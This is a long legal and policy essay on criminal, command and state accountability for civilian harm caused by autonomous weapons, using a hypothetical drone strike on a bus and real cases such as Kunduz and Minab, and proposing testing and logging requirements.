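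Many scholars conclude that Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness. Others point out that the definition of the crime of attacking civilians includes the word "intentionally", and they debate whether that word covers *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law that applies to people who foresee a likely harm and accept it. The same commander could therefore be convicted in a national court that follows the protocol but acquitted at the ICC.

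Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in 5 percent of its attacks. A commander who orders one attack is far from certain that it will hit civilians. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. A commander who orders all 100 is virtually certain that at least one will hit a civilian truck, but does not know which.

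This is probably not enough for a conviction at the ICC. Each attack is aimed at a military target, and if the total civilian harm across attacks counted, almost any long bombing campaign would be a crime. In a court that can convict for recklessness, though, the test results could be damaging evidence, especially if the commander could easily have kept the weapon away from civilian roads.

Experts also disagree about how much a user must know about the weapon. Some want users to understand how it works internally, while others think it is enough to know what effects it will have in a particular attack. Bo and colleagues add that no one in a large organization can know everything, so users may assume in good faith that earlier testing was sound.

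That makes the weapon's manual important evidence. Legal reviewers can set out where a weapon is lawful to use, and the unit can read these limits in the manual. If the manual contains a warning against using the weapon in villages and a commander sends the weapon into one, the commander will find it hard to claim not to have known the danger.

### Why an honest mistake is seldom a war crime

A supervisor who mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier and lets the attack continue intends to attack a military target, not civilians. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defense if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires. The mistake need not be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that a supervisor made an absurd one.

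The shooting down of Iran Air 655 shows how much a mistaken belief about the target can excuse. If the US Navy's findings are correct, it was not the war crime of attacking civilians, because the crew of the Vincennes believed they were firing at an attacking fighter.

Supervisors of autonomous weapons are likely to make many mistakes of this kind. Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias, complicated displays and opaque software can keep users from noticing a risk, which makes even negligence hard to prove. A badly designed control station can therefore cause a wrongful attack and also give the operator a defense.

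Some national laws cover more conduct than the treaties do. A few states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and in the United States the ordinary law on negligent killing could apply to some deaths in war. Soldiers in an international conflict are immune from prosecution for ordinary violence only if they comply with international humanitarian law. A military court could also punish a careless operator for neglecting a duty without treating the neglect as a war crime.

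### What command responsibility requires

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who did not order or join in a crime can still be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. Courts developed the doctrine in trials after the Second World War, and both treaties now contain a version of it.

| Element | Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Rome Statute, Article 28, for military commanders |
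|---|---|---|
| Relationship | A subordinate of the superior commits a breach | Forces under the commander's effective control commit a crime |
| Knowledge | The superior knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion | The commander knew or should have known |
| Failure | The superior did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress the breach | The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime or report it to the authorities |
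| Link between failure and crime | Not mentioned | The crime resulted from a failure to exercise proper control |

**Effective control** means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. Rank helps to prove it but is not enough. In the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic, ICC judges listed signs of control, including the power to give orders and ensure they were followed, to discipline or replace people, and to withdraw forces from the fighting. A commander whose subordinates ignore orders may lack effective control.

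**Knowledge** is easier to prove under command responsibility than in a direct charge. Under the protocol and the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the commander must at least have had information that warned of the crimes. Under the ICC's stricter "should have known" test, commanders must also find out what their forces are doing. A commander who never asks for reports on what the unit's drones hit, and gets no warning from any source, might escape liability under the older test but could be negligent under the ICC's.

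**Whether a commander failed to act** depends on what the commander could have done. Courts have mentioned measures such as training troops in the law, obtaining reports on attacks, postponing an operation and planning it to lower the risk of crimes. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not allowed enough for the difficulties of commanding troops from far away.

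ICC judges disagree on whether a commander's failure to act must have caused the crime. Some would ask whether the crime would very probably not have happened if the commander had acted, while others see no need to prove a causal link. Requiring one makes little sense for a failure to punish, because the crime has already happened.

### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

These rules assume that the subordinates are people. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) proposes treating the weapon as the subordinate. The paper is about software that chooses its own targets inside computer networks, but its reasoning would also cover a drone.

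Buchan and Tsagourias argue that soldiers and autonomous weapons both work within a system of command that sets their tasks and limits, and that both make some decisions themselves. A commander controls soldiers through orders, training and discipline, and controls a weapon through technical means such as programming, live monitoring, software changes and a way to shut it down. Whether these means give the commander effective control depends on the weapon's design and on how far the commander can supervise and override it. For Buchan and Tsagourias, supervision therefore largely determines whether command responsibility applies.

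A weapon has no guilty mind, so they also have to explain how it could commit a crime. They suggest that software can have a kind of knowledge, but they prefer to argue that a harmful and forbidden act is enough. A commander has to step in before a crime is complete and need not know which subordinate is about to commit it. They argue that a commander who let a mentally impaired soldier kill civilians would be liable even though the soldier had an excuse. This fits their view that the doctrine punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty, not for sharing in somebody else's crime.

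Spadaro replies that commanders direct, limit and withdraw every kind of weapon, yet nobody calls an ordinary missile a subordinate. Command responsibility also obliges a commander to punish offenders or hand them over for prosecution, which is impossible with a machine. Since effective control means being able to carry out those duties, a commander cannot have it over a weapon.

Spadaro also rejects the comparison with the impaired soldier. People can normally form criminal intent and are excused only rarely, whereas a machine can never form it. Spadaro would require a complete crime, including the guilty mind. Without that requirement, a commander could become a war criminal because of a malfunction that nobody intended or foresaw, which would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault.

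Spadaro has the better reading of current law. The Rome Statute covers only natural persons, and the members of the UN weapons convention agreed in 2019 that nobody should treat autonomous weapons as if they were human. Buchan and Tsagourias's proposal would also help least in the cases that most need it, because they accept that a commander's control is doubtful when a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene or is out of contact. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and could not communicate with its operators once inside the plant.

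They do offer a useful test for the period before launch. A reasonable commander, they write, would not deploy a weapon in an environment where the commander has not tested it, cannot control it, or cannot reliably predict what it will do. A court could use that test to judge a commander's own decision without treating the weapon as a soldier.

### Liability through the people who run the weapon

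Under Spadaro's argument, a commander could still be liable for crimes committed by the operators, programmers and other people who work with the weapon, because they are ordinary subordinates whom the commander can train, order, discipline and report.

The weakness of this route is that the commander is liable only if the operator committed a crime. If the weapon's autonomy keeps the operator from knowing that an attack will hit civilians, the operator commits no crime, so the commander is not liable either.

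A first malfunction may therefore leave both the operator and the commander without criminal liability, but it also puts them on notice. If the commander then lets operators keep using the faulty weapon, and they do so with the state of mind the crime requires, the commander is liable for failing to prevent the crime. Spadaro accepts that the commander may have to take the whole system out of use until someone reprograms it. Commanders would also have to make sure operators know how the weapon can fail and how to deactivate it.

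Commanders often change posts during a war. International courts have generally held that commanders answer only for crimes committed while they were in control, so a new commander is not liable for failing to punish crimes from before the handover. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree. They think the new commander has a duty to deal with past crimes too. On either view, an incoming commander who reads reports of earlier wrongful strikes has been warned that another could happen.

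Engineers and programmers are harder to prosecute. The most likely charge is assisting a war crime, but many teams contribute to the software, often before the war has begun. An engineer who adjusts target settings for a unit during the war is easier to connect to an attack than one who wrote code years earlier. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which Bo and colleagues expect to be difficult to prove.

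### A tank formation that scatters among civilians

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a group of drones to attack a tank formation in open country. Before the drones arrive, the tanks scatter into a village. A drone mistakes a parked bus for a tank and destroys it, killing twelve civilians. Who could be prosecuted depends on how the commander set up the mission and its supervision.

| Arrangement | Operator | Commander |
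|---|---|---|
| The operator has 30 seconds to abort each attack | Possibly liable after recognizing the bus and letting the attack continue | Possibly liable for failing to prevent or punish the operator's crime |
| The authorization lasts four hours and nobody checks | Probably not liable | Liable for the launch if virtually certain that civilians would be hit; possibly liable for recklessness outside the ICC |
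| One operator has 20 drones, and the commander knew of earlier errors | Probably not liable without also knowing of the errors | Possibly liable for recklessness; liability as a superior is disputed |

#### Thirty seconds to abort

Suppose the drone sends a clear picture of the bus, with passengers climbing out, and signals that it will attack in 30 seconds. The operator recognizes the bus and does nothing. This operator knew the attack was coming, could have stopped it, and had orders to watch for exactly this situation.

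The main legal obstacle is that the operator failed to act. A national court could convict if its law punishes omissions, but the outcome at the ICC is uncertain. A prosecutor might try to get around the problem by arguing that launching the drone and then knowingly letting it continue was a single attack.

If the operator honestly thought the bus was a tank, there is no war crime. An operator who thought it was probably a bus but let the attack continue was at least reckless, so the choice of court could decide the case. Investigators would also need to check whether the operator really had 30 seconds, because a picture that took 25 seconds to load would have left only five.

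The commander is not automatically liable for a crime that came without warning. But if records from the previous month show that this operator had let several drones attack obvious civilian vehicles, then under the ICC's standard the commander should have known that it might happen again. A commander who learns about the bus afterward and neither investigates nor reports it can be liable for that failure alone.

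#### Four hours without a check

In this version the operator launches the drones at a formation that really is in open country. The commander has authorized them to search for four hours, the drones have no communications link, and nobody looks again. The tanks reach the village in the second hour, and the bus explodes in the third.

The operator did not know about the bus and could not have stopped the attack. Unless the operator had reason at launch to expect the danger, a prosecutor would have almost nothing to charge. If the operator committed no crime, the commander cannot be held liable for a subordinate's crime.

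The commander could be guilty for the decision to launch, even under the ICC's strict test, if staff had warned that the tanks always sheltered in this village and that the drones would almost certainly hit villagers. More often, the commander would have known only that the situation might change. Suppose staff had calculated, as in the earlier example, an 86 percent chance that the authorization would be out of date after four hours. A commander who launched anyway took a large risk. But 86 percent is the chance that the facts have changed, not that civilians will die, so it does not prove that civilian deaths were virtually certain.

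Buchan and Tsagourias's approach might not help the prosecutor much, because the commander could not reach the drones after launch. This arrangement gives civilians the least protection and also makes it hardest to convict anybody.

#### Twenty drones and a history of errors

Now the operator can abort attacks but is watching 20 drones. All of them report a target at about the same time, each with a 30-second countdown. A proper check takes 20 seconds, so the operator finishes one and is partway through a second when time runs out. The bus is among the targets the operator never looks at. On two earlier missions, the software had mistaken civilian vehicles for tanks, and the commander had read the reports.

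The operator had a stop control but could not realistically use it for the bus. If nobody had mentioned the earlier errors, the operator had no particular reason to expect an error. A conviction would be unjust and is unlikely.

The commander knew about the errors and chose to use so many drones that the errors were hard to catch. That is good evidence of recklessness, and a court that accepts recklessness could convict the commander directly. The ICC requires virtual certainty, so two earlier errors would probably not be enough there, though errors on nearly every mission might be.

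Whether the commander is also liable as a superior depends on whether a human subordinate must have committed a crime. In Buchan and Tsagourias's view, the drone's attack on the bus could be enough, since the commander had warning and could have launched fewer drones or fixed the fault first. In Spadaro's view, the commander is not liable as a superior because the operator committed no crime.

A commander who hides the error reports from the operator is therefore harder to convict as a superior than one who shares them. If the commander had shown the operator the reports and the operator had launched all 20 drones anyway, the operator might have been reckless. In some courts, that recklessness would make the launch a crime, and the commander would be liable for it as the operator's superior. Prosecutors can avoid rewarding secrecy by charging the commander directly. Under Article 25 of the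 Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else who is innocent, but the prosecutor must still prove the commander's own intent.

#### How far the case supports the claim

The three versions partly support the claim about supervision. All three involve the same bus and the same twelve deaths, but the defendants differ because the operator knew different things and had different options in each. In the second and third versions, however, a conviction depends mostly on whether the court punishes recklessness, which a force cannot change by reorganizing its supervision.

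Better supervision does not always make more people liable. An operator with good information may stop the attack, so that no crime occurs, while poor information may make the attack more likely and also protect everyone from conviction. The "should have known" test weakens the incentive to stay ignorant, but it applies only to superiors and, on Spadaro's view, only after a subordinate has committed a crime.

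### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks critics overstate these difficulties. In passages from his *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) quoted by Bo, he points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime either. The same is true of a soldier who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller thinks an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

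In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) would allow an autonomous weapon only where it can comply with international humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers, and would make the state prove it. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. The drones in the village are therefore near the limit of what his argument could justify.

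Whether the gap is larger also depends on how one measures it. Suppose that in one campaign human soldiers would wrongly attack civilians ten times, with three of the attacks being deliberate crimes, while autonomous weapons would do so four times, always by mistake. With the weapons, the number of attacks that no court can punish falls from seven to four, but the share rises from 70 to 100 percent. Heller cares most about how many civilians die, and on that measure the weapons are better. If real campaigns produced similar numbers, this would be a strong reason to use the weapons, but it would not excuse a commander who could have prevented one of the four mistakes.

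Bo accepts that the law already leaves many wartime mistakes unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. Calling an outcome a mistake can hide the decisions that made it likely. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent, with the staff blaming the commander for pressing them for a low casualty estimate and the commander blaming the staff's information.

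Bo also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors, because people choose the training data and settings, and the software shapes what people decide. She expects prosecutions to shift from people who attack to people who fail to supervise, and from intent toward risks a person could foresee.

Heller's comparison works best for a true accident, such as one caused by a hidden fault in a missile. It works less well for the operator with 20 drones, because the commander created the conditions for the error and had been warned. Bo's approach would make it easier to hold that commander liable, but judges would have to accept recklessness as enough for liability, or governments would have to change the law. Heller's critics cannot assume that human soldiers would have spared the bus, because soldiers misidentify vehicles too.

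A shift toward punishing failures to supervise risks blaming operators for faults in the technology. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, found that in aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying. As Bo quotes her, "the nearest human operators were being blamed" for the technology's shortcomings. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo sees the same tendency in some cases involving self-driving vehicles.

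The operator with 20 drones is in that position. The order names this person as the supervisor, the control panel has an abort button, and the log shows that nobody pressed it. The requirement to prove knowledge and capacity should protect the operator from a war crimes conviction, but it offers less protection from a negligence charge or a ruined career. Investigators should establish whether the operator had the information and time to stop that attack before asking why the operator did not. If the operator had neither, they should turn to whoever set the number of drones, wrote the countdown into the software and approved the arrangement.

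## Holding the state and its forces to account, and the records this takes

Even when no operator or commander is guilty of a crime, the state that sent the weapon may still have broken the law. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation "if the case demands". The United States has not joined the protocol, but it is a party to a 1907 Hague convention that contains the same rule.

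### How a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

A claim against a state requires conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. Intent matters only if the obligation requires it. Boutin adds that a breach need not cause damage and can happen before anyone uses the weapon, for example if a state buys one without checking that it can comply with humanitarian law.

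In the hypothetical case of the drone that destroyed a bus, the staff may have relied on an old image, the commander may have allowed too long a search, and the operator may have had too many drones to watch. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be guilty of a war crime. But they all belong to the armed forces, so the state broke the law if together they failed to take feasible precautions.

Boutin asks whether an attack still counts as the state's conduct if the operator had little control over it. The operator's lack of control would be a weak defense for the state, because members of its forces chose to launch the weapon.

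It is harder to decide whether an honest mistake breaks the law. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes distinction as an objective duty, meaning that the target must actually be military. The United States also accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. On the objective view, attacking the bus was a breach whatever anyone believed. On the American view, the state can defend itself by showing that its people had good grounds for their mistake, so the case depends on what they checked. Failing to verify the target would be a separate breach on either view.

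### Immunity, secrecy and proof

The families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because American law does not allow claims over the military's combat activities in wartime. Suing a state in another country's courts seldom works either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity even in cases about Nazi war crimes.

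The families eventually received money because Iran's government took its own case to the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims, without admitting legal liability. That route needs a government willing to bring the claim and a court whose jurisdiction both states accept.

Victims also have to prove what happened, while the state holds the orders, images and logs. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ruled that Dutch forces had unlawfully bombed a residential compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007. The Dutch government had not given the court enough information to show that its forces could reasonably treat the compound as a military target. Where a court expects the state to justify an attack in this way, a good record protects the state as well as the victims.

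### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued that states should be held accountable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons, without the need to find a guilty individual. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation without a criminal conviction. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In a 2022 article with the same main title, she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful.

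Under the broader version, the bus passengers' families would have to show whose drone killed their relatives, but not what the operator knew. The state would also have a financial reason to supervise its weapons better, and this reason would be stronger if the state had to pay more for each death. Suppose an extra operator would prevent five civilian deaths a year. At $1 million per death, the state would save $5 million a year, far more than the operator costs. At $6,000 per death, it would save $30,000, and a budget officer might decide not to hire the operator.

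Human Rights Watch rejected no-fault compensation in *Mind the Gap* (2015), before Crootof's first article appeared. It argued that governments were unlikely to adopt such a scheme, and that paying victims does not assign blame, deter wrongdoing or recognize that someone wronged them. Another objection is that rich states could treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians.

These objections show that war torts cannot replace criminal law, but Crootof proposes using them alongside it. The political objection is stronger. States that have protected themselves from lawsuits over unlawful attacks have little reason to accept liability for lawful ones.

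### What military investigation and discipline can reach

Armed forces can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. In the United States, a commander can order an administrative inquiry in which an officer collects documents and takes statements. Depending on the findings, the force can reprimand people, remove them from their posts, punish them without a trial or send them to a court-martial.

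Just Security points to dereliction of duty, an offense under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, deliberately or through negligence. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent to hit civilians. A commander who read reports of earlier errors and then gave one operator 20 drones might therefore be guilty of dereliction even if no court could convict them of a war crime.

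Clear supervision orders make this offense much easier to prove, because they establish who had the duty. But the article covers only people subject to military law, so it would not normally apply to a civilian analyst or a software company. The penalties are much lighter than for a war crime, and the military whose conduct is in question usually decides whether to prosecute.

### The two Black Hawks

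On April 14, 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft used to track other aircraft and direct fighters, was supervising the airspace. The crew had been in contact with the helicopters, and the AWACS's equipment had picked up their identification signals. But nobody in the crew warned the fighter pilots, who mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

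The Air Force court-martialed Captain Jim Wang, who led the controllers on the AWACS, for dereliction of duty, but the court acquitted him in 1995. The Air Force also dropped its case against one of the fighter pilots, so no court convicted anyone. Later that year, the Air Force's chief of staff barred several of the officers involved from flying duties for at least three years.

Military juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors thought Wang had done his duty or thought the duty was someone else's. The case illustrates how hard it is to identify one responsible person in a crew of 19. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the area and another handled those inside it, but control of the helicopters never properly passed from one to the other. A written handover would have shown who was responsible for them when the fighters arrived.

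### The Kunduz hospital

On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The charity Doctors Without Borders ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to the US military.

US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, published its findings in April 2016. The gunship's crew was looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized, about 400 meters from the hospital. The gunship had taken off early without the list of protected sites, and a communications failure kept the crew from receiving it in the air. When the target coordinates led the crew to an empty field, they chose the hospital because it roughly matched the description of the building.

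Headquarters still had a chance to stop the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Staff there had the list of protected sites but didn't match the coordinates to the hospital.

Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that these violations were not a war crime because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures, but none faced criminal charges. The military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

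After the Kunduz hospital airstrike, the US military disciplined more people than a war crimes trial could have punished, but Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, considered the penalties far too light. It had asked for an independent international inquiry, which would have needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments.

### Who checked the target in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Counts of the children killed range from about 120 to 168. People choose a Tomahawk's target, so no autonomous weapon selected the school. The case is relevant because several people could have caught the error before launch.

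The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and its playground was visible in satellite images. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note. The analyst's software wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets.

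The target-development software also warned users that its intelligence on Iran was out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's anonymous sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war.

It is much less clear who looked at this target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but does not say whether it used an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Semafor describes what human reviewers would normally have done in the last two days, but could not establish whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That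 Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

No public account identifies who approved the target or shows whether that person saw a warning. It is also unclear whether anyone reassessed the strike between missiles. Just Security reports three missiles, the second of which hit a room where children were sheltering after the first, while Bloomberg reports two.

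#### What AI did and did not do

The US military used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, to help find targets in Iran. There is no public evidence that either Maven or Claude selected the school as a target. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people.

Erfan's article supports a narrower claim than its headline, which blames AI. Staff used Maven to do hours of work in minutes, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting gaps in it. After the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. On this evidence, AI may have made people less careful, but the wrong label was already in the database.

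#### An inquiry nobody outside can read

In March, Reuters (2026) reported that the military had opened an administrative inquiry that could lead to disciplinary action. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April. In July, Cohen reported that Central Command still held the findings and let only a handful of officers see what witnesses had said. Central Command had not ordered the usual full intelligence review of the strike. An official told Cohen that the inquiry replaced that review and that the case needed more work because the failures went back years.

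In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials would hold the findings until after the November elections. The findings are not known to have been released since, and the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

Just Security concludes that a war crimes conviction is unlikely on the known facts because nobody in the targeting process seems to have known the building was a school. It considers a dereliction of duty charge more realistic if investigators can link a particular person to the failure to update or check the data. Cohen's later report that warnings were bypassed strengthens the case for that charge. The system may have recorded who dismissed each warning and when, but only the military can check this.

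### What must exist before the first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". For an autonomous weapon, the answer often depends on the operator. A drone that sometimes confuses buses with tanks might be lawful near a road only if its operator reliably catches the error.

Reviewers therefore need results from tests of the weapon and its crew together. Suppose the software targets a civilian vehicle in 20 of every 1,000 engagements. Reviewers who assume that operators will stop 80 percent of those attacks will expect 4 to go ahead, but if tests show that operators stop only 30 percent, the expected number is 14.

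Testers need many trials to show that a crew reliably catches errors. If a crew catches ten planted errors out of ten, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it catches at least 74 percent of such errors. To support a claim of 90 percent, it would have to catch 29 out of 29, because a crew that caught exactly 90 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing so (0.9^29 is about 0.047). The trials must also give each operator the normal number of weapons to supervise.

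Boutin recommends testing how people and the system work together before the state buys it, when the buyer can still demand changes. Before the first use, the unit should have:

- the legal review, with any limits on where and how to use the weapon
- the results of the crew tests, including errors the crew missed
- a list of known faults that operators and commanders have read
- a working recorder that the crew has tried out

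The crew should repeat the tests after any change to the software or to what the operator sees.

### A record of each use

| What to record | Legal question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| **Authorization:** who permitted the use, against which targets, where and until when, and how old the intelligence was | Who decided upon the attack, and did it stay within that decision? |
| **Watch:** who could stop the weapon at each moment, how many others that person was watching, and every handover | Who had a duty to act? |
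| **Screen:** what the display showed, including warnings, faults and warnings someone dismissed | What did the supervisor know, or what should the supervisor have noticed? |
| **Time:** when the alert and the picture appeared, and the last moment at which a stop would have worked | Could the supervisor have prevented the attack? |
| **Interventions:** every attempt to stop or change the attack, including failed attempts and calls from other people | Did people do what was feasible? |
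| **Link:** when it failed and returned, the last command the weapon received, and what it did next | Was a stop still possible, and did the weapon follow its lost-link order? |
| **Weapon:** software version, mode and settings | Did the unit use the weapon as reviewers had approved? |

The record needs data from both the weapon and the control station. Suppose a drone alerts its operator at 14:02:00 and destroys a bus at 14:02:30. The drone's log contains no abort command, which makes the operator look negligent. But the control station's log shows that the picture finished loading at 14:02:25, the link failed at 14:02:27 and the operator pressed abort at 14:02:28. The operator reacted within three seconds of the picture loading, so investigators should examine the slow picture, the failed link and whoever approved a 30-second countdown. If the two clocks had differed by a few seconds, investigators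 could not have been sure whether the operator acted before or after the link failed.

A technical log also does not prove that an order was valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that, for AI agents in general, current protocols can show that a system had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority or whether someone validly granted that authority. For a weapon, a login shows that someone used the commander's account, but the unit also needs the order itself and proof that the person who gave it had the power to do so.

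### How the UN text compares

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's provisional draft of December 18, repeats the 2019 principle of human responsibility in its accountability section. States "must" ensure individual accountability and have effective internal ways to investigate, report and act on incidents that may break humanitarian law. They "should" provide understandable displays, instructions for personnel, and training on what the weapon can and cannot do.

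The draft's section on preparation calls for legal reviews, new reviews after significant changes, realistic testing and measures against automation bias. These fit well with testing the crew, although the draft does not specifically require the supervising crew to take part in the testing.

The draft does not require anyone to keep a record. A state could have an investigation office and good training and still be unable to find out what an operator saw. Requiring the record in the table would fix this. The investigations are also "internal", so the draft would not by itself give victims or other states access to a report like the one on Minab. The US Senate's draft defense act would require records of target selection data and logic. This is more specific but still leaves out much of what the crew saw and did.

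In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes the measures on displays and training, but insists that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim is too strong for state responsibility, since a state is responsible for what its forces do even if they deploy a weapon nobody can stop. It is much closer to the truth for individual criminal liability.

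A treaty may be a long way off, since Russia blocked formal negotiations in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). A force can adopt the record without waiting for a treaty.

### Logs that stay secret, and logs that show only a button

A state can keep even a perfect log secret, as the Minab inquiry shows. International courts offer only limited help. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 concerned mines that damaged British warships off Albania, and the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the waters. But when Britain refused to produce its own naval orders, the judges drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal.

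A force can make logs harder to hide or alter by automatically sending a sealed copy to an office outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general. The office can also keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Legislators could set a deadline for a public summary with the secret details removed. A government could still break these rules, but it would have to do so openly instead of just letting an inquiry drag on.

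A poor log may record only a button press, such as "approved, 14:02:28", which does not show whether the operator looked at the target. A better log also keeps a copy of the screen and records how long the operator spent on it. This shows what the operator could have seen, but not what the operator understood, so investigators still need to interview the crew soon after the strike, before their memories change to fit what they learn about it. Bo and colleagues caution that experts do not yet understand well how much digital logs will help trace an unlawful attack to particular people.

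### Whether recording slows operations

A crew defending a ship cannot fill in a form for every shot, so most of the record should be automatic. People should add only the authorization and the handovers, which they should be giving anyway. On a gun such as the Phalanx, the computer can save the radar track, the mode and every override, and the crew can explain its decisions after the attack.

Storing the data is easy. Screen video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 18 gigabytes in an eight-hour watch, and separate video from 20 drones would take up 360 gigabytes, which fits on one small drive. Sending that much over a jammed radio link is much harder, and the transmissions may reveal the unit's position. The control station should therefore store the video it receives, while the drone sends only short messages about its mode, target and last command. Those messages matter because the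 drone usually destroys its own recorder when it attacks. If the link fails, some of the record will be missing, which is another reason to write down the limits and the lost-link order before launch.

An operator who fears that investigators will study every second of a recording may hesitate, or may approve whatever the software recommends because that seems easier to defend. The US military runs separate safety investigations after accidents, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they speak freely. It could do the same for autonomous weapons, giving the raw logs to both safety and disciplinary investigators but keeping the safety interviews out of disciplinary cases. Disciplinary investigators would lose some evidence against individuals, but the military would have a better chance of hearing about a near miss before the same fault killed someone.
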